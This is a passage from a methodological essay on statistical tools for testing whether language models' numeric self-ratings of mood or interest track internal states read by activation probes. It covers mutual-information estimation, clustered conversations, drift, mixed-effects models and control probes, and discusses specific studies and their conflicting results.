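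The true mutual information is unknown for real data, so Abdelaleem and colleagues also propose a check. The researcher splits the data into two, three or more equal parts, computes the estimate on each part, and plots the average for each split against the number of parts. If the points lie on a straight line, extending it to zero parts estimates the value for unlimited data. If they don't, the researcher should report that the estimation failed. On pairs of noisy images of handwritten digits that shared about 3.3 bits, this method gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 samples.

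The check works for plug-in estimates too. Their bias is proportional to 1/N, so halving the data doubles it. For 400 unrelated observations in a ten-by-ten table, the estimate would rise from about 0.15 bits to about 0.29 in each half. If these two estimates are plotted against 1/N, the line through them reaches about zero bits at 1/N = 0. If the data come from conversations, each part should contain only whole conversations.

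*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which no estimator did best on every test. One test used pairs of photographs that shared only their class, with each image compressed to 16 numbers and the true mutual information between 0 and 2.3 nats. KSG's error was never more than 0.01 nats. WKL, another nearest-neighbour method, had an error equal to the true value in every case, so its estimate was apparently always zero. On uncompressed images of handwritten digits, neither method finished within the time limit, while MINE's error was at most 0.40 nats when the images shared their class.

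In the test most relevant to self-reports, one variable was continuous and the other was a rounded copy of it, as a written digit might be of an internal state. Both nearest-neighbour methods did worse on this test than on two continuous normal variables. At the best setting for each, the average error rose from 1.80 to 2.23 nats for KSG and from 1.48 to 4.84 nats for WKL. These averages include cases with many dimensions and far more information than a digit can carry, so the errors for a rating should be smaller. Foresti and colleagues still recommend nearest-neighbour methods for small samples with few dimensions and low mutual information, as in most self-report data.

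Another approach is to train a neural network to estimate mutual information directly. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained one on 625,000 artificial datasets whose mutual information was known. On samples of 10 to 500 observations, it needed about half as many observations as the next best method to give reliable estimates. A second version also gives well-calibrated uncertainty intervals. The network can be less accurate on data unlike its training data, and ratings that are nearly all 7 may well be such data.

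### From R² to bits

If the score and the rating are jointly normal, no special estimator is necessary, because the correlation determines the information:

I(S; R) = −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits.

In this case r² is also the share of variance explained, R², so the formula converts R² into mutual information. The inverse is R² = 1 − 2^(−2I).

| Pearson's r | R² | Mutual information in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
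| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.83 |

Near the top of the table, small errors in r become large errors in bits. Foresti and colleagues give this as one reason even good estimators perform poorly when the true information is high.

In the rewritten version of their study, Martorell and Bianchi report that the probe reading taken before the question explained 2.0% of the variance in the rating, averaged over the cases with a significant positive association. The reading taken after the question explained 13.6%. If the variables were normal, these shares would equal about 0.015 and 0.105 bits. A plug-in estimate from a ten-by-ten table of the 1,000 observations per model would have a bias of 0.058 bits, four times the first figure, so it could have made the earlier reading look far more informative than it was.

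If both variables are continuous but only one is normal, the formula still gives a lower bound. Bowsher and Voliotis prove that the true information is then at least −½ log₂(1 − r²). A researcher whose probe scores are roughly normal can therefore use their correlation with the expected rating to estimate the minimum mutual information.

They also prove a stronger version that replaces r² with the share of variance explained by the best-fitting curve, provided the curve is one-to-one and its fitted values are normally distributed. This suggests a way to convert isotonic R² into bits, but only if R² is computed on held-out data, since the in-sample value is too high.

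The conversion fails for collapsed outputs. For the written digits in the ten-turn example, the Pearson correlation of 0.52 converts to 0.23 bits, and the isotonic R² of 1 converts to infinitely many bits. The mutual information can't exceed the digits' entropy, which is 0.47 bits.

### Information without direction

Relabeling the values of either variable one-to-one does not change their mutual information. If a model reported 9 − R instead of R, calling its best moods its worst, its ratings would have the same mutual information with the probe. The same is true if it swapped its digits according to an arbitrary code, writing 3 for its best mood and 8 for its worst. Anyone who knew the code could recover the state from these ratings, but a user who took them at face value would be misled.

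The reversed focus ratings of Llama-3.1-8B, from the previous section, had a correlation of −0.23 with the probe. If we treat this as a Pearson correlation between normal variables, it converts to 0.04 bits of mutual information, the same as a correlation of +0.23. Mutual information alone would therefore make the ratings look like a weak but correct report, so it needs to be reported with a signed statistic, as isotonic R² does.

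## Repeated measurements, drift and the moment of reading

Most of the significance tests described so far assume that every pair of probe score and rating is an independent observation. But turns of the same conversation resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of independent observations. Scores and ratings can also both drift over a conversation, which makes them correlate even if neither influences the other. The timing of the probe reading matters too, because asking a model about its state can change that state.

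### Why 400 turns are not 400 observations

In the March version of their study, Martorell and Bianchi collected ten ratings per concept from each of 40 conversations. One conversation was about recovering from burnout and another about planning a birthday surprise. If the burnout conversation has a low wellbeing score and a low rating throughout, and the birthday conversation has high ones, the later turns add little information beyond the first.

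The intraclass correlation measures this repetition. It is the share of a variable's variance that lies between conversations, as opposed to between turns of one conversation. If the probe score has an intraclass correlation of a, the rating has one of b, and each conversation has m turns, then n turns estimate a weak correlation about as precisely as

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)·a·b]

independent observations would. If a and b are both 0.5, 400 turns are worth about 123 observations. If both are 0.8, they are worth 59, and if nothing changes within a conversation, they are worth 40. The standard error of a correlation near zero is then 0.09, 0.13 or 0.16, compared with 0.05 for 400 independent observations.

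Treating clustered observations as independent can change a conclusion. Martorell and Bianchi used random directions as controls, and one of them had a Spearman correlation of 0.17 with the focus ratings. With 400 independent observations, the p-value would be about 0.0007, and a researcher would conclude that the model reports on a direction chosen at random. Martorell and Bianchi allowed for the clustering and got a p-value of 0.09, roughly what the same correlation would give with 100 independent observations.

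They used a cluster bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. Draw 40 conversations at random from the 40, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten turns of each conversation drawn, and compute the statistic on the resulting 400 turns.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

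Resampling whole conversations makes the interval reflect how much the result depends on which conversations the study happened to include. In the rewritten version, Martorell and Bianchi resample topics, which keeps together conversations that different models had on the same topic.

### How drift produces a correlation

A cluster bootstrap corrects the uncertainty of a correlation but not its cause. Suppose that a probe score rises over a conversation because the text is getting longer, and that the rating rises because the model becomes more agreeable. If the two have nothing else in common, their correlation over all turns is

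r_SR = r_St × r_Rt,

where r_St and r_Rt are their correlations with the turn number t. If each correlates with the turn at 0.7, they correlate with each other at 0.49. Collecting more conversations doesn't help, because every conversation contains the same drift. The bootstrap would just give a narrower interval around 0.49.

The partial correlation removes the linear effect of the turn:

r_SR·t = (r_SR − r_St·r_Rt) / √[(1 − r_St²)(1 − r_Rt²)].

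Drift can also hide a real relation. Suppose the score falls over the conversation (r_St = −0.5) and the rating rises (r_Rt = 0.5), but at any given turn a higher score goes with a slightly higher rating (partial correlation 0.2). The correlation over all turns is then −0.10.

In the ten-turn example, the probe score equals the turn number, so r_St is 1 and the partial correlation is 0/0. We can't tell from this one conversation, with any statistic, whether the rating follows the state or only the turn. To separate them, we would need other conversations in which the score rises at a different rate or falls.

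With many conversations, the simplest solution is to compute the correlation separately at each turn. All the observations then come from the same turn, so drift common to the conversations can't contribute, and each conversation supplies only one observation. The estimates are less precise, since each uses only 40 observations, and testing ten of them requires a correction for multiple tests. Such a correlation also describes only differences between conversations. If the topic fixes both the score and the rating at the first turn and neither changes afterwards, every per-turn correlation could be high even though the ratings never followed a change of state.

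The permutation test described for isotonic R² also accounts for drift, because swapping ratings between whole conversations leaves the shared drift in the shuffled data.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model uses all the turns at once and accounts for both problems. In its basic form, for conversation c and turn t, it is

R_ct = β₀ + β₁·S_ct + β₂·log t + u_c + ε_ct.

In words, the rating is the sum of a general starting level, a multiple of the probe score, a drift that depends only on the turn, a constant for the conversation, and an error. The coefficient of interest is β₁, the difference in rating that goes with a one-unit difference in score at the same turn. If the researcher divides both variables by their standard deviations (SDs), β₁ is in SDs of the rating per SD of the score.

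The model treats the constants u_c as draws from a normal distribution and estimates only their variance. This random intercept lets some conversations have higher ratings than others throughout, and it keeps the model from counting each conversation's ten turns as ten independent pieces of evidence. Because the model uses the logarithm of the turn number, drift slows as the conversation goes on, with as much change between turns 1 and 2 as between turns 5 and 10.

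If β₂·log t is left out, the drift is still in the data, and the coefficient on the probe score absorbs it. The mixed model behind the pooled results had a random intercept but no turn term in the March version, and has both in the rewritten version.

With a random intercept, β₁ still averages the relation between conversations' average scores and average ratings with the relation between score and rating within a conversation. A researcher can separate the two by replacing S_ct with two predictors, the conversation's average score and the turn's deviation from that average. Someone monitoring a model during a conversation needs the within-conversation relation.

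### The March results

The pooled results of the March version were Spearman correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 and isotonic R² of 0.12 to 0.54. The mixed model was consistent with these results, with a positive slope for all four concepts (p < 0.00001 for each). Martorell and Bianchi recognised that separate influences shifting both measures over time might have produced these results, so they also computed the correlations within single turns.

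At the first turn, the correlation was 0.52 for wellbeing, 0.55 for interest, 0.65 for impulsivity and 0.26 for focus. The first three concepts had significant correlations at all ten turns. Focus had them at eight turns, or six after correction for multiple tests. Shared drift is therefore not the main explanation. In the pooled data, too, drift could hardly have produced a positive correlation for wellbeing or impulsivity, because the wellbeing score had no detectable trend and the impulsivity score rose slightly on average while the rating fell.

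The most striking March results came from Llama-3.1-8B, with Spearman correlations of 0.93 for wellbeing and 0.96 for interest, and isotonic R² values of 0.90 and 0.93. Its wellbeing score and rating both rose clearly during the conversations. But the score rose by only about 0.013 per turn and had a standard deviation of 0.101, so its correlation with the turn number was about 0.37. Even if the rating had depended only on the turn, a steady drift could have produced a correlation between the two of at most about 0.37.

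The average R² was 0.12 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.37 for the 3-billion model and 0.61 for the 8-billion model, and Martorell and Bianchi concluded that introspection can improve with size. These averages exclude two cases in which steering moved the rating the wrong way, one of which was impulsivity in the 8-billion model. That model's 0.61 is therefore the average of two near-perfect values and a value of 0.007 for focus.

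Some estimates were unstable even for a single model. In the unsteered baseline runs for steering the 3-billion-parameter model, focus had a correlation of 0.27 and an R² of 0.04, down from 0.40 and 0.12 in the main analysis. The correlations for the other three concepts changed by no more than 0.04, but the R² for interest rose from 0.54 to 0.66.

### The rewritten version

The rewritten version covers eight models, with 100 conversations for each. Martorell and Bianchi now conclude that a model's numeric self-report is not informative about its state before the question.

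Averaged over the eight models, the ratings of all four concepts rose by 0.30 to 0.86 points between the first turn and the tenth. Over the same turns, the probe scores measured before the question rose by 0.64 SD for impulsivity but fell by 0.63 SD for wellbeing, 0.51 for interest and 0.33 for focus.

One possible explanation is that the probes stop working once a conversation is under way. Martorell and Bianchi checked this by instructing the models to adopt one pole or the other of each concept. After the first turn, the probes still separated the poles in the right direction in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was significant in 31.

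With the turn term in the statistical model, 13 of the 32 combinations had a significant positive association between the rating and the score before the question. Without it, only 7 did, and 11 had a significant negative association. For wellbeing, six language models had a significant positive association when the turn term was included. When Martorell and Bianchi removed it, two of the six associations became significantly negative (Llama 8B and Gemma 4B) and two lost their significance (Gemma 12B and 27B). Including the turn term tests whether a higher score goes with a higher rating at the same point in a conversation. Without the term, the association also reflects how the two change as the conversation proceeds, and they often moved in opposite directions.

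The logarithm did not fit the drift perfectly. On a logarithmic curve, about 70% of the change between turns 1 and 10 occurs after turn 2, which would be a fall of 0.44 SD for wellbeing. When Martorell and Bianchi refitted the model without the first turn, wellbeing fell by only 0.17 SD from turn 2 to turn 10. Some drift may therefore have remained in the adjusted associations. Correlations within single turns don't depend on the shape of the drift, and they were also weak, averaging about 0.1 for the scores from before the question.

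### Readings before and after the question

In the rewritten version, the researchers read each probe at four places. The prior reading is the average over the model's last response before the rating question. The start reading comes from the token where that response begins, and the post reading comes from the token where the answer to the rating question begins. For the next reading, the researchers leave out the rating question, continue the conversation with the user's next ordinary message, and read the probe where the model's response to that message begins.

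The next reading is a useful comparison for the post reading. Both come from the beginning of a response to a new user message, but one message is the rating question and the other is an ordinary remark.

The table gives the association between the score and the rating, adjusted for the turn and averaged over the eight models, in standard deviations of the rating per standard deviation of the score.

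| Reading | Wellbeing | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Prior | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Post | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Next | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The number of tokens used does not explain why the strength of the association differs between the prior and post readings. The prior reading averages over many tokens and the post reading uses one, but the start reading also uses one and behaves like the prior reading.

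The previous section gave the average share of variance explained as 2.0% for the prior reading and 13.6% for the post reading. These averages cover different sets of cases (13 and 19, respectively), and both are too high because they include only significant positive results. Over all 32 combinations, the averages are 1.0% and 8.4%. The post reading still explains far more of the variance in the rating than the prior reading does, but it leaves more than nine-tenths unexplained.

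Results also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. For the concept "interest" in Llama 8B, the association was 0.11 for the prior reading and 0.88 for the post reading. In the March version, the Spearman correlation for the same model and concept was 0.96, using scores from before the question.

The question itself changes the scores. Martorell and Bianchi measured the displacement as

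(mean post reading − mean next reading) / SD of the next readings.

| Question asked | Wellbeing | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About the model's state | −2.8 | −5.3 | −1.1 | 3.0 |
| About response length | −2.9 | −5.2 | −1.4 | 2.7 |

The average size of the displacement is about 3 SD in both rows, so it does not depend on asking about feelings. Individual models varied widely. The interest score fell by 9.4 SD in Qwen 7B, while the impulsivity score changed by only 0.2 SD in Llama 3B. The focus score fell by 4.7 SD in Llama 1B but rose by 3.8 SD in Gemma 27B, which is partly why the average for focus is small.

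A displacement of 3 SD does not necessarily mean that the model has become much sadder and more bored. Martorell and Bianchi trained the probes on ordinary prose answers, and a model that is about to give a short rating may have different activations for many reasons unrelated to mood. Also, if the question lowered every score by exactly 3 SD, the post reading would keep the conversations in the same order and all correlations would be unchanged.

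The correlation between the start reading and the next reading, which are one ordinary exchange apart, was 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the concept. The correlation between the post reading and the next reading was only 0.00 to 0.17, and it was about as low after the question about length. Whatever the probe detects therefore persists fairly well through an ordinary message but mostly does not persist through a request for a rating.

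Some dependence on the earlier conversation remains. The association at the post reading changed as the conversation went on, and Martorell and Bianchi note that it would not have if the question replaced the state entirely. The steering results support the same division, since steering Llama 3B moved the rating mainly when the researchers applied it from the question onwards.

A reading of the model's activations taken after the question may also partly capture the coming answer, so it can support only the claim that the rating agrees with the activations while the model answers. To claim that the rating reveals the model's state before the question, a study needs a reading taken before the question.

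### Possible reasons for the reversal

The rewritten version does not mention the March results or explain why its own results differ so much. Martorell and Bianchi changed many things at once.

| | March version | Rewritten version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 5, up to 8 billion parameters | 8, up to 27 billion parameters |
| Conversations per model | 40 | 100 |
| Topics | 40 everyday topics | 100 topics, 40 of them written to elicit one pole of a concept |
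| Probe direction | Scaled to length one | Normalised by variance |
| Layers | Best layer and two on either side | One |
| Main statistics | Spearman's ρ and isotonic R² over all turns | Standardised slope with a turn term |

They also ran the models in the rewritten version with weights rounded to 4 bits (quantisation), which slightly alters the activations.

The evidence suggests that the better statistic did not cause the reversal. On the new data, adding the turn term raised the number of significant positive associations from 7 to 13, which made the results more favourable to self-reports. The two versions also differ in their correlations within single turns, which do not depend on the choice of statistical model. These correlations were 0.26 to 0.65 at the first turn in the March version, and averaged about 0.1 in the rewritten version for readings from the same place in the conversation.

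The drift suggests that the probes are a more likely source. Llama-3.2-3B appears in both versions, and the next table gives its estimated changes from turn 1 to turn 10. The March figures for the rating are the slope per turn multiplied by nine.

| Concept | Rating, March | Rating, rewritten | Probe score, March | Probe score, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wellbeing | +0.15 | +0.36 | No clear trend | −0.32 SD |
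| Interest | +0.89 | +1.26 | Rise | −0.39 SD |
| Focus | +0.38 | +0.52 | Rise | −0.35 SD |
| Impulsivity | −0.11 | −0.01 | Slight rise | +0.47 SD |

The ratings behaved similarly in the two versions, but the probe scores for interest and focus rose in one and fell in the other. This difference was in the probe scores themselves, before any statistic related them to the ratings. Llama 8B shows the same contrast for wellbeing. In the March version, its rating rose by about 1.3 points and its probe score also rose. In the rewritten version, its rating rose by about 1.4 points but its probe score fell by 0.86 SD.

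The normalisation could have had such an effect, because a plain dot product can depend mostly on a few very large activations, and rescaling may change what the score responds to. The choice of layers could matter too. The new topics are a less obvious explanation, because a wider range of moods should usually strengthen a correlation. At the start reading, the topics written to elicit one pole did give a stronger correlation than the everyday ones (0.27 against 0.13).

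None of this identifies the cause of the disagreement. Applying both sets of probes to both sets of conversations would separate the effects of the probes and the conversations. Until someone does this, neither version gives a reliable estimate of how strongly ratings track a model's state before the question, although the rewritten one has more data and better controls. The disagreement does show that two reasonable ways of building a "wellbeing" probe for the same model can give scores that move differently. Researchers who rely on a single probe should therefore check whether their result holds when they change the normalisation and layer.

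### Self-rated sentiment in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, reports a similar comparison for a much larger system. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, interviewed Mythos 5 about its circumstances. It started from 41 questions and repeated each about 40 times, varying the style and follow-ups. When a question concerned a potentially negative aspect of its situation, Mythos 5 rated its overall sentiment from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). Its average rating was 4.51, slightly above neutral.

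For each of 57 emotion probes, Anthropic computed the Spearman correlation between the probe's activation and the rating. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.4 in size, with 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated". As expected, probes for pleasant emotions correlated positively with the rating and probes for unpleasant ones negatively. Other Claude models had correlations of similar size.

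Anthropic read the probes at the token that opens the assistant turn in which the model gave its rating. This reading comes after the request for a rating, so the correlations don't show whether the ratings track a state that existed beforehand. Anthropic often reads probes at this token because earlier work found that the emotions active there predict the emotions in the coming response. That makes the token useful for predicting what a model will write, but it also makes some correlation with the rating unsurprising.

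The wording of a question also affected these probes' readings. The emotion readings became more positive when Anthropic introduced its questions as part of an interview by its model welfare team. Anthropic warns that the probes respond to surface meaning and context, and it interprets the results cautiously.

Clustering by question is a bigger concern here than drift over turns. An interview about a model's retirement may produce both a lower rating and more negative activations than one about its training, whoever the interviewer is. If interviews on the same question were nearly identical, there would be at most 41 independent observations, and each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.16. If the 57 probes were unrelated to the ratings and independent of one another, the largest correlation would then exceed 0.40 about half the time. With 1,640 independent interviews, it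 would rarely exceed 0.1.

The truth lies between these extremes. Ratings did vary within questions, since interviewers who led the model in a positive direction got ratings 0.85 points higher on average than those who led it in a negative direction. The 57 probes also overlap in meaning, so they are less likely to produce a strong correlation by chance than 57 independent probes would be. Computing correlations separately within each question would show how much of the 0.40 comes from differences between questions. A reading from the turn before the rating request would show how much of the correlation was present before the model had to answer.

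## Ruling out what the input alone reveals

A probe reading taken before the rating question can show that a rating agrees with an earlier state, but not that the model used that state to produce the rating. If the conversation affected the state and the rating through separate computations, they would correlate even though neither affects the other. Drift over turns is a special case of this, and the formula for the correlation it produces applies to any feature of the text that affects both.

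### Labels derived from a model's own activations

Ji-An and colleagues adapted a technique called neurofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their brain activity and learn to change it. They showed Llama-3.1-8B sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour, each with a label of 0 or 1. The label showed whether the model's own activations on that sentence scored low or high along a chosen direction. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence.

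Accuracy rose with the number of examples. It was highest for the direction trained to separate moral from immoral behaviour, but it was also substantial for principal components, most of which overlap little with that direction. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor some of their activations, though far fewer than an ideal observer could. Their design is useful because it specifies exactly which internal quantity the report should match and leaves the activations in their natural range, whereas steering may push them outside it. They say the design does not reveal abilities beyond ordinary in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

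Because the new sentence is also in the prompt, the model may not need access to its activations as such to label it. If most sentences labelled 1 describe moral behaviour, the model can learn to label moral sentences 1. Singh and colleagues tested this explanation with a separate control for each kind of direction.

For the moral direction, the control was a probe trained on shuffled morality labels. This gives an arbitrary direction in the model's activations, but a model that could read its activations might still perfectly predict labels based on that direction. Accuracy dropped close to that of always guessing the more common label.

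Principal components have no training labels to shuffle, so Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the component labels from the input embeddings, the vectors that the network looks up for each token before it computes anything. The classifiers' only input was each sentence's average embedding, which doesn't preserve word order. When trained on as many sentences as the model had examples, the classifiers matched or exceeded the model's accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results on both tests.

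The embedding classifiers show that matching the model's accuracy doesn't require privileged access, although the model might have reached it in another way. The shuffled labels show that the model's success depended on the meaning of the sentences. But an arbitrary direction may also be harder to learn from examples, so the failure doesn't prove that the model has no access to any of its activations. Singh and colleagues also say that some version of the task might still demonstrate privileged access.

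Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study of conflicting beliefs. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models false evidence against facts they had learned, such as evidence that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer, sorted the strengths into three groups, and asked the models to predict the group from 30 examples. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the same groups from the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the sentence or the false evidence. The classifiers were more accurate than the models in every comparison, scoring between 0.48 and 0.57 while the models scored between 0.42 and 0.54.

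The result shows that the names alone carry enough information to explain the models' accuracy, perhaps because they reveal how common an entity is in the training text. The classifiers had the advantage of learning from up to 450 examples, so we can't conclude that they learn better than the models.

Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access would not be enough for introspection in a strong sense. A model reads its own activations when it classifies the sentiment of a review, but nobody thinks it is introspecting. Like Lindsey, they would also require the model to represent something about its own processing.

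### Why conditioning on the whole input fails

An obvious remedy is to compute the mutual information between rating and probe score conditional on the input, I(R; S | X). But the text fixes the activations, so S is a constant once X is known. A constant shares no information with anything, and therefore

I(R; S | X) = 0.

This holds whether the model bases its rating entirely on S or ignores S. Sampling the rating doesn't help, because it varies R but not S. A researcher who repeated one conversation a hundred times would get a hundred identical probe scores and couldn't compute a correlation between them and the ratings.

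To get an informative answer, the researcher can condition on what a limited observer could learn from the text, or vary S while keeping the text the same.

### Observers with limited capacity

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the example of an encrypted message. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but an enemy without the key can't use any of it. Their definition therefore begins with a set V of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(R | X) be the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(R) the lowest when it sees nothing. The usable information is

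I_V(X → R) = H_V(R) − H_V(R | X).

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor. If V contains only linear predictions with normal errors of a fixed size, usable information is proportional to R². Unlike mutual information, it can increase through computation, as it does when someone decrypts a message. A network can likewise turn information that is hard to extract from a conversation into a simple direction in its activations, so privileged access can be a meaningful idea even though the text determines the activations. Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, because for typical sets of predictors the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N with N samples, even in many dimensions.

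For self-reports, the relevant quantity is how much the probe score adds to what the observer already knows. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend the definition to this case. If B is a baseline description of the text, then

I_V(S → R | B) = H_V(R | B) − H_V(R | B, S).

The researcher can estimate it by comparing log losses on new conversations, as with ordinary mutual information, except that both predictors also see B.

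A more common method is to fit one predictor on B and another on S, then take the difference in their performance. This can give the wrong answer when B and S contain different information. Suppose the uncertainty about the rating is 1.2 bits with no information, 0.9 bits given the text features, 1.0 bits given the probe score, and 0.8 bits given both. The probe score does worse than the text features by 0.1 bits, which looks like a negative result, but adding the probe score to the text features reduces the uncertainty from 0.9 to 0.8 bits.

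Hewitt and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind when they looked for parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model. Subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer above the word embeddings and 0.16 bits for the second. Conditioning on the embeddings raised these to 0.22 and 0.20, so the second layer had lost less information than subtraction suggested.

The result always depends on the observer. The average word embedding is a weak observer, and a language model that reads the whole conversation is much stronger. An observer with no limits could run a copy of the network, which would make the conditional information zero again. Song, Lederman and colleagues would require the model to do better than any process that is available to a third party and uses no more computation. Testing every such process is hard, but a study can at least specify its observer and try a few stronger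 ones.

Another language model given the same input is a demanding observer to compare against. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they measured how much more probability a model assigned to one sentence than the other, and how strongly it favored that sentence when asked about grammar. They then correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model.

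If a model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match a very similar model's probabilities. But a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a model trained from a different random starting point. The test loses power when two such models have nearly identical probabilities, because a model's access to its own probabilities would then look like access to the other's. Song, Mahowald and Hu reduced this problem by using only the 294 of 1,048 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest.

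Even when the probe score adds usable information, the model may not have used the state to produce the rating. For example, an observer that uses only individual words could miss sarcasm that the model detects. Sarcasm could then lower the wellbeing score and the rating separately, and the score would improve the prediction of the rating beyond B. A stronger observer would rule out this explanation, but it could always miss another feature.

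### Controls for the probe

The probe also needs a control, because a flexible classifier can learn a task from almost any detailed input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Low selectivity suggests that the probe is memorising words.

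The method assumes that the activations contain nothing that helps with the random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on real parts of speech, even though other tests suggested it was the most selective probe compared. Activations often preserve a word's identity, which is enough for a probe to look up the word's random label.

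In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) reduce the activations to a simpler description, such as which word is present, rather than randomising the labels, and measure how much information about the property is lost. With probes of unlimited capacity, this amount can never be negative, because processing the activations cannot increase their mutual information with the property. In practice, researchers estimate it from the losses of two trained probes, and the estimate is accurate only if both probes fit about equally well (*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, 2020).

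The best control breaks only the relation being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether activations from different points in a model's written reasoning can help it solve a task. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in area under the ROC curve for one model and 0.263 for the other. For self-reports, the equivalent is to shuffle the training labels among texts with the same turn number or topic.

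### Partial correlation and what to adjust for

Partial correlation applies the same idea to ranks or raw values. With several control variables, the researcher predicts S and R separately from the controls, then correlates the two sets of residuals.

*Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) used the rank version to test a probe for the errors of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The probe predicts the loss on each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. But much of the loss can also be predicted from the model's output confidence, the probability of its most likely token.

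| Control variables | Spearman correlation of probe score and loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.549 |
| Output confidence | 0.283 |
| Output confidence and size of the activation vector | 0.282 |
| The same two and entropy of the token probabilities | 0.196 |

Output confidence accounts for nearly all of the correlation's drop from 0.549 to 0.282. Across 13 models, controlling for output confidence and the size of the activation vector removed 57.7% of the correlation on average. A probe trained on shuffled labels had a partial correlation of only 0.014, so the remaining correlation was not noise.

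This adjustment suits Carmichael's purpose of testing whether a probe can catch errors that output confidence misses, but it could be a mistake in a study of self-reports. Suppose an internal state of uncertainty lowers the output confidence, and that lowers the confidence the model states. If the first link has a correlation of 0.7 and the second 0.8, the state and the report correlate at 0.56. Adjusting for output confidence reduces that correlation to zero, although the state determines part of the report. Output confidence is a mediator here, a step on the path from cause to effect, so adjusting for it removes the effect the researcher is looking for. Adjusting for the activations at the answer position would do the same.

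Adjusting for something that both the model's state and its rating affect can create a correlation between them where none exists. For example, the text a model writes after its rating may depend on both. If the state and the rating are uncorrelated but each correlates with the tone of that text at 0.6, adjusting for tone gives them a partial correlation of −0.56.

The safest variables to adjust for are therefore those that precede the state, such as the topic, the turn and the user's messages. The model's own earlier replies are a harder case. A low mood might make a reply gloomy, and that reply might lower the model's later rating. Adjusting for the reply's tone removes this indirect effect. That is correct if the claim is about privileged access, because anyone could have read the reply, but wrong if the claim is only that the state affects the rating in some way, which is all that Comșa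 and Shanahan's definition of introspection requires.

Measurement error in the control variables also leaves some of the confounding in place. Suppose the cheerfulness of the text correlates at 0.8 with both the score and the rating, and fully explains the correlation of 0.64 between them. If the researcher's measure of cheerfulness has a reliability of 0.5, the partial correlation will be 0.47 instead of 0. So a positive partial correlation is weak evidence of privileged access unless the control variables are good measures of what the text reveals.

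### Specificity

A rating can also track an internal state other than the one the model was asked to rate. In the rewritten version of their study, Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating with the probes for all four concepts, using readings from after the question. The rating was most strongly associated with its own concept's probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and concept. If the four probes were interchangeable, we would expect about 8. On average, the rating's association with its own probe was 0.08 standard deviations weaker than its association with the strongest of the other three.

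The ratings were somewhat specific to their concepts. They were more strongly associated with their own probes than when Martorell and Bianchi shuffled the probes among the concepts (p = 0.013), and in five of the eight models the wellbeing rating was most strongly associated with the wellbeing probe. But in Llama 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Testing only the interest rating against the interest probe would not have revealed this.

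Overlap between the probes explained little of the result. Similarity in their directions accounted for about 3% of the variation in these associations, and similarity in their scores for about 11%. Ratings of different concepts at the same turn were more correlated (0.23 on average) than the corresponding probe scores (−0.10 before the question and 0.02 after it). This suggests that a common influence on the answers, such as a general tendency towards high or low numbers, makes the ratings less specific.

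Martorell and Bianchi also asked each model to rate the user's state. Depending on the concept, the model's rating of itself had an association of 0.27 to 0.38 with its rating of the user. The association with its rating of "the assistant", which is the same subject in the third person, was 0.31 to 0.44. For focus, the association with the user was the stronger of the two. The small difference between these associations suggests that the self-ratings mostly describe the conversation, although some resemblance is reasonable, since a pleasant conversation might put both parties in a good mood. Larger models distinguished themselves from the user better, but their ratings did not become more specific to the right probe.

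### Changing the state while the text stays the same

An experimenter can avoid having to choose an observer by changing S directly. If two runs have identical text and differ only in the internal state, the text can't explain a difference in the reports.

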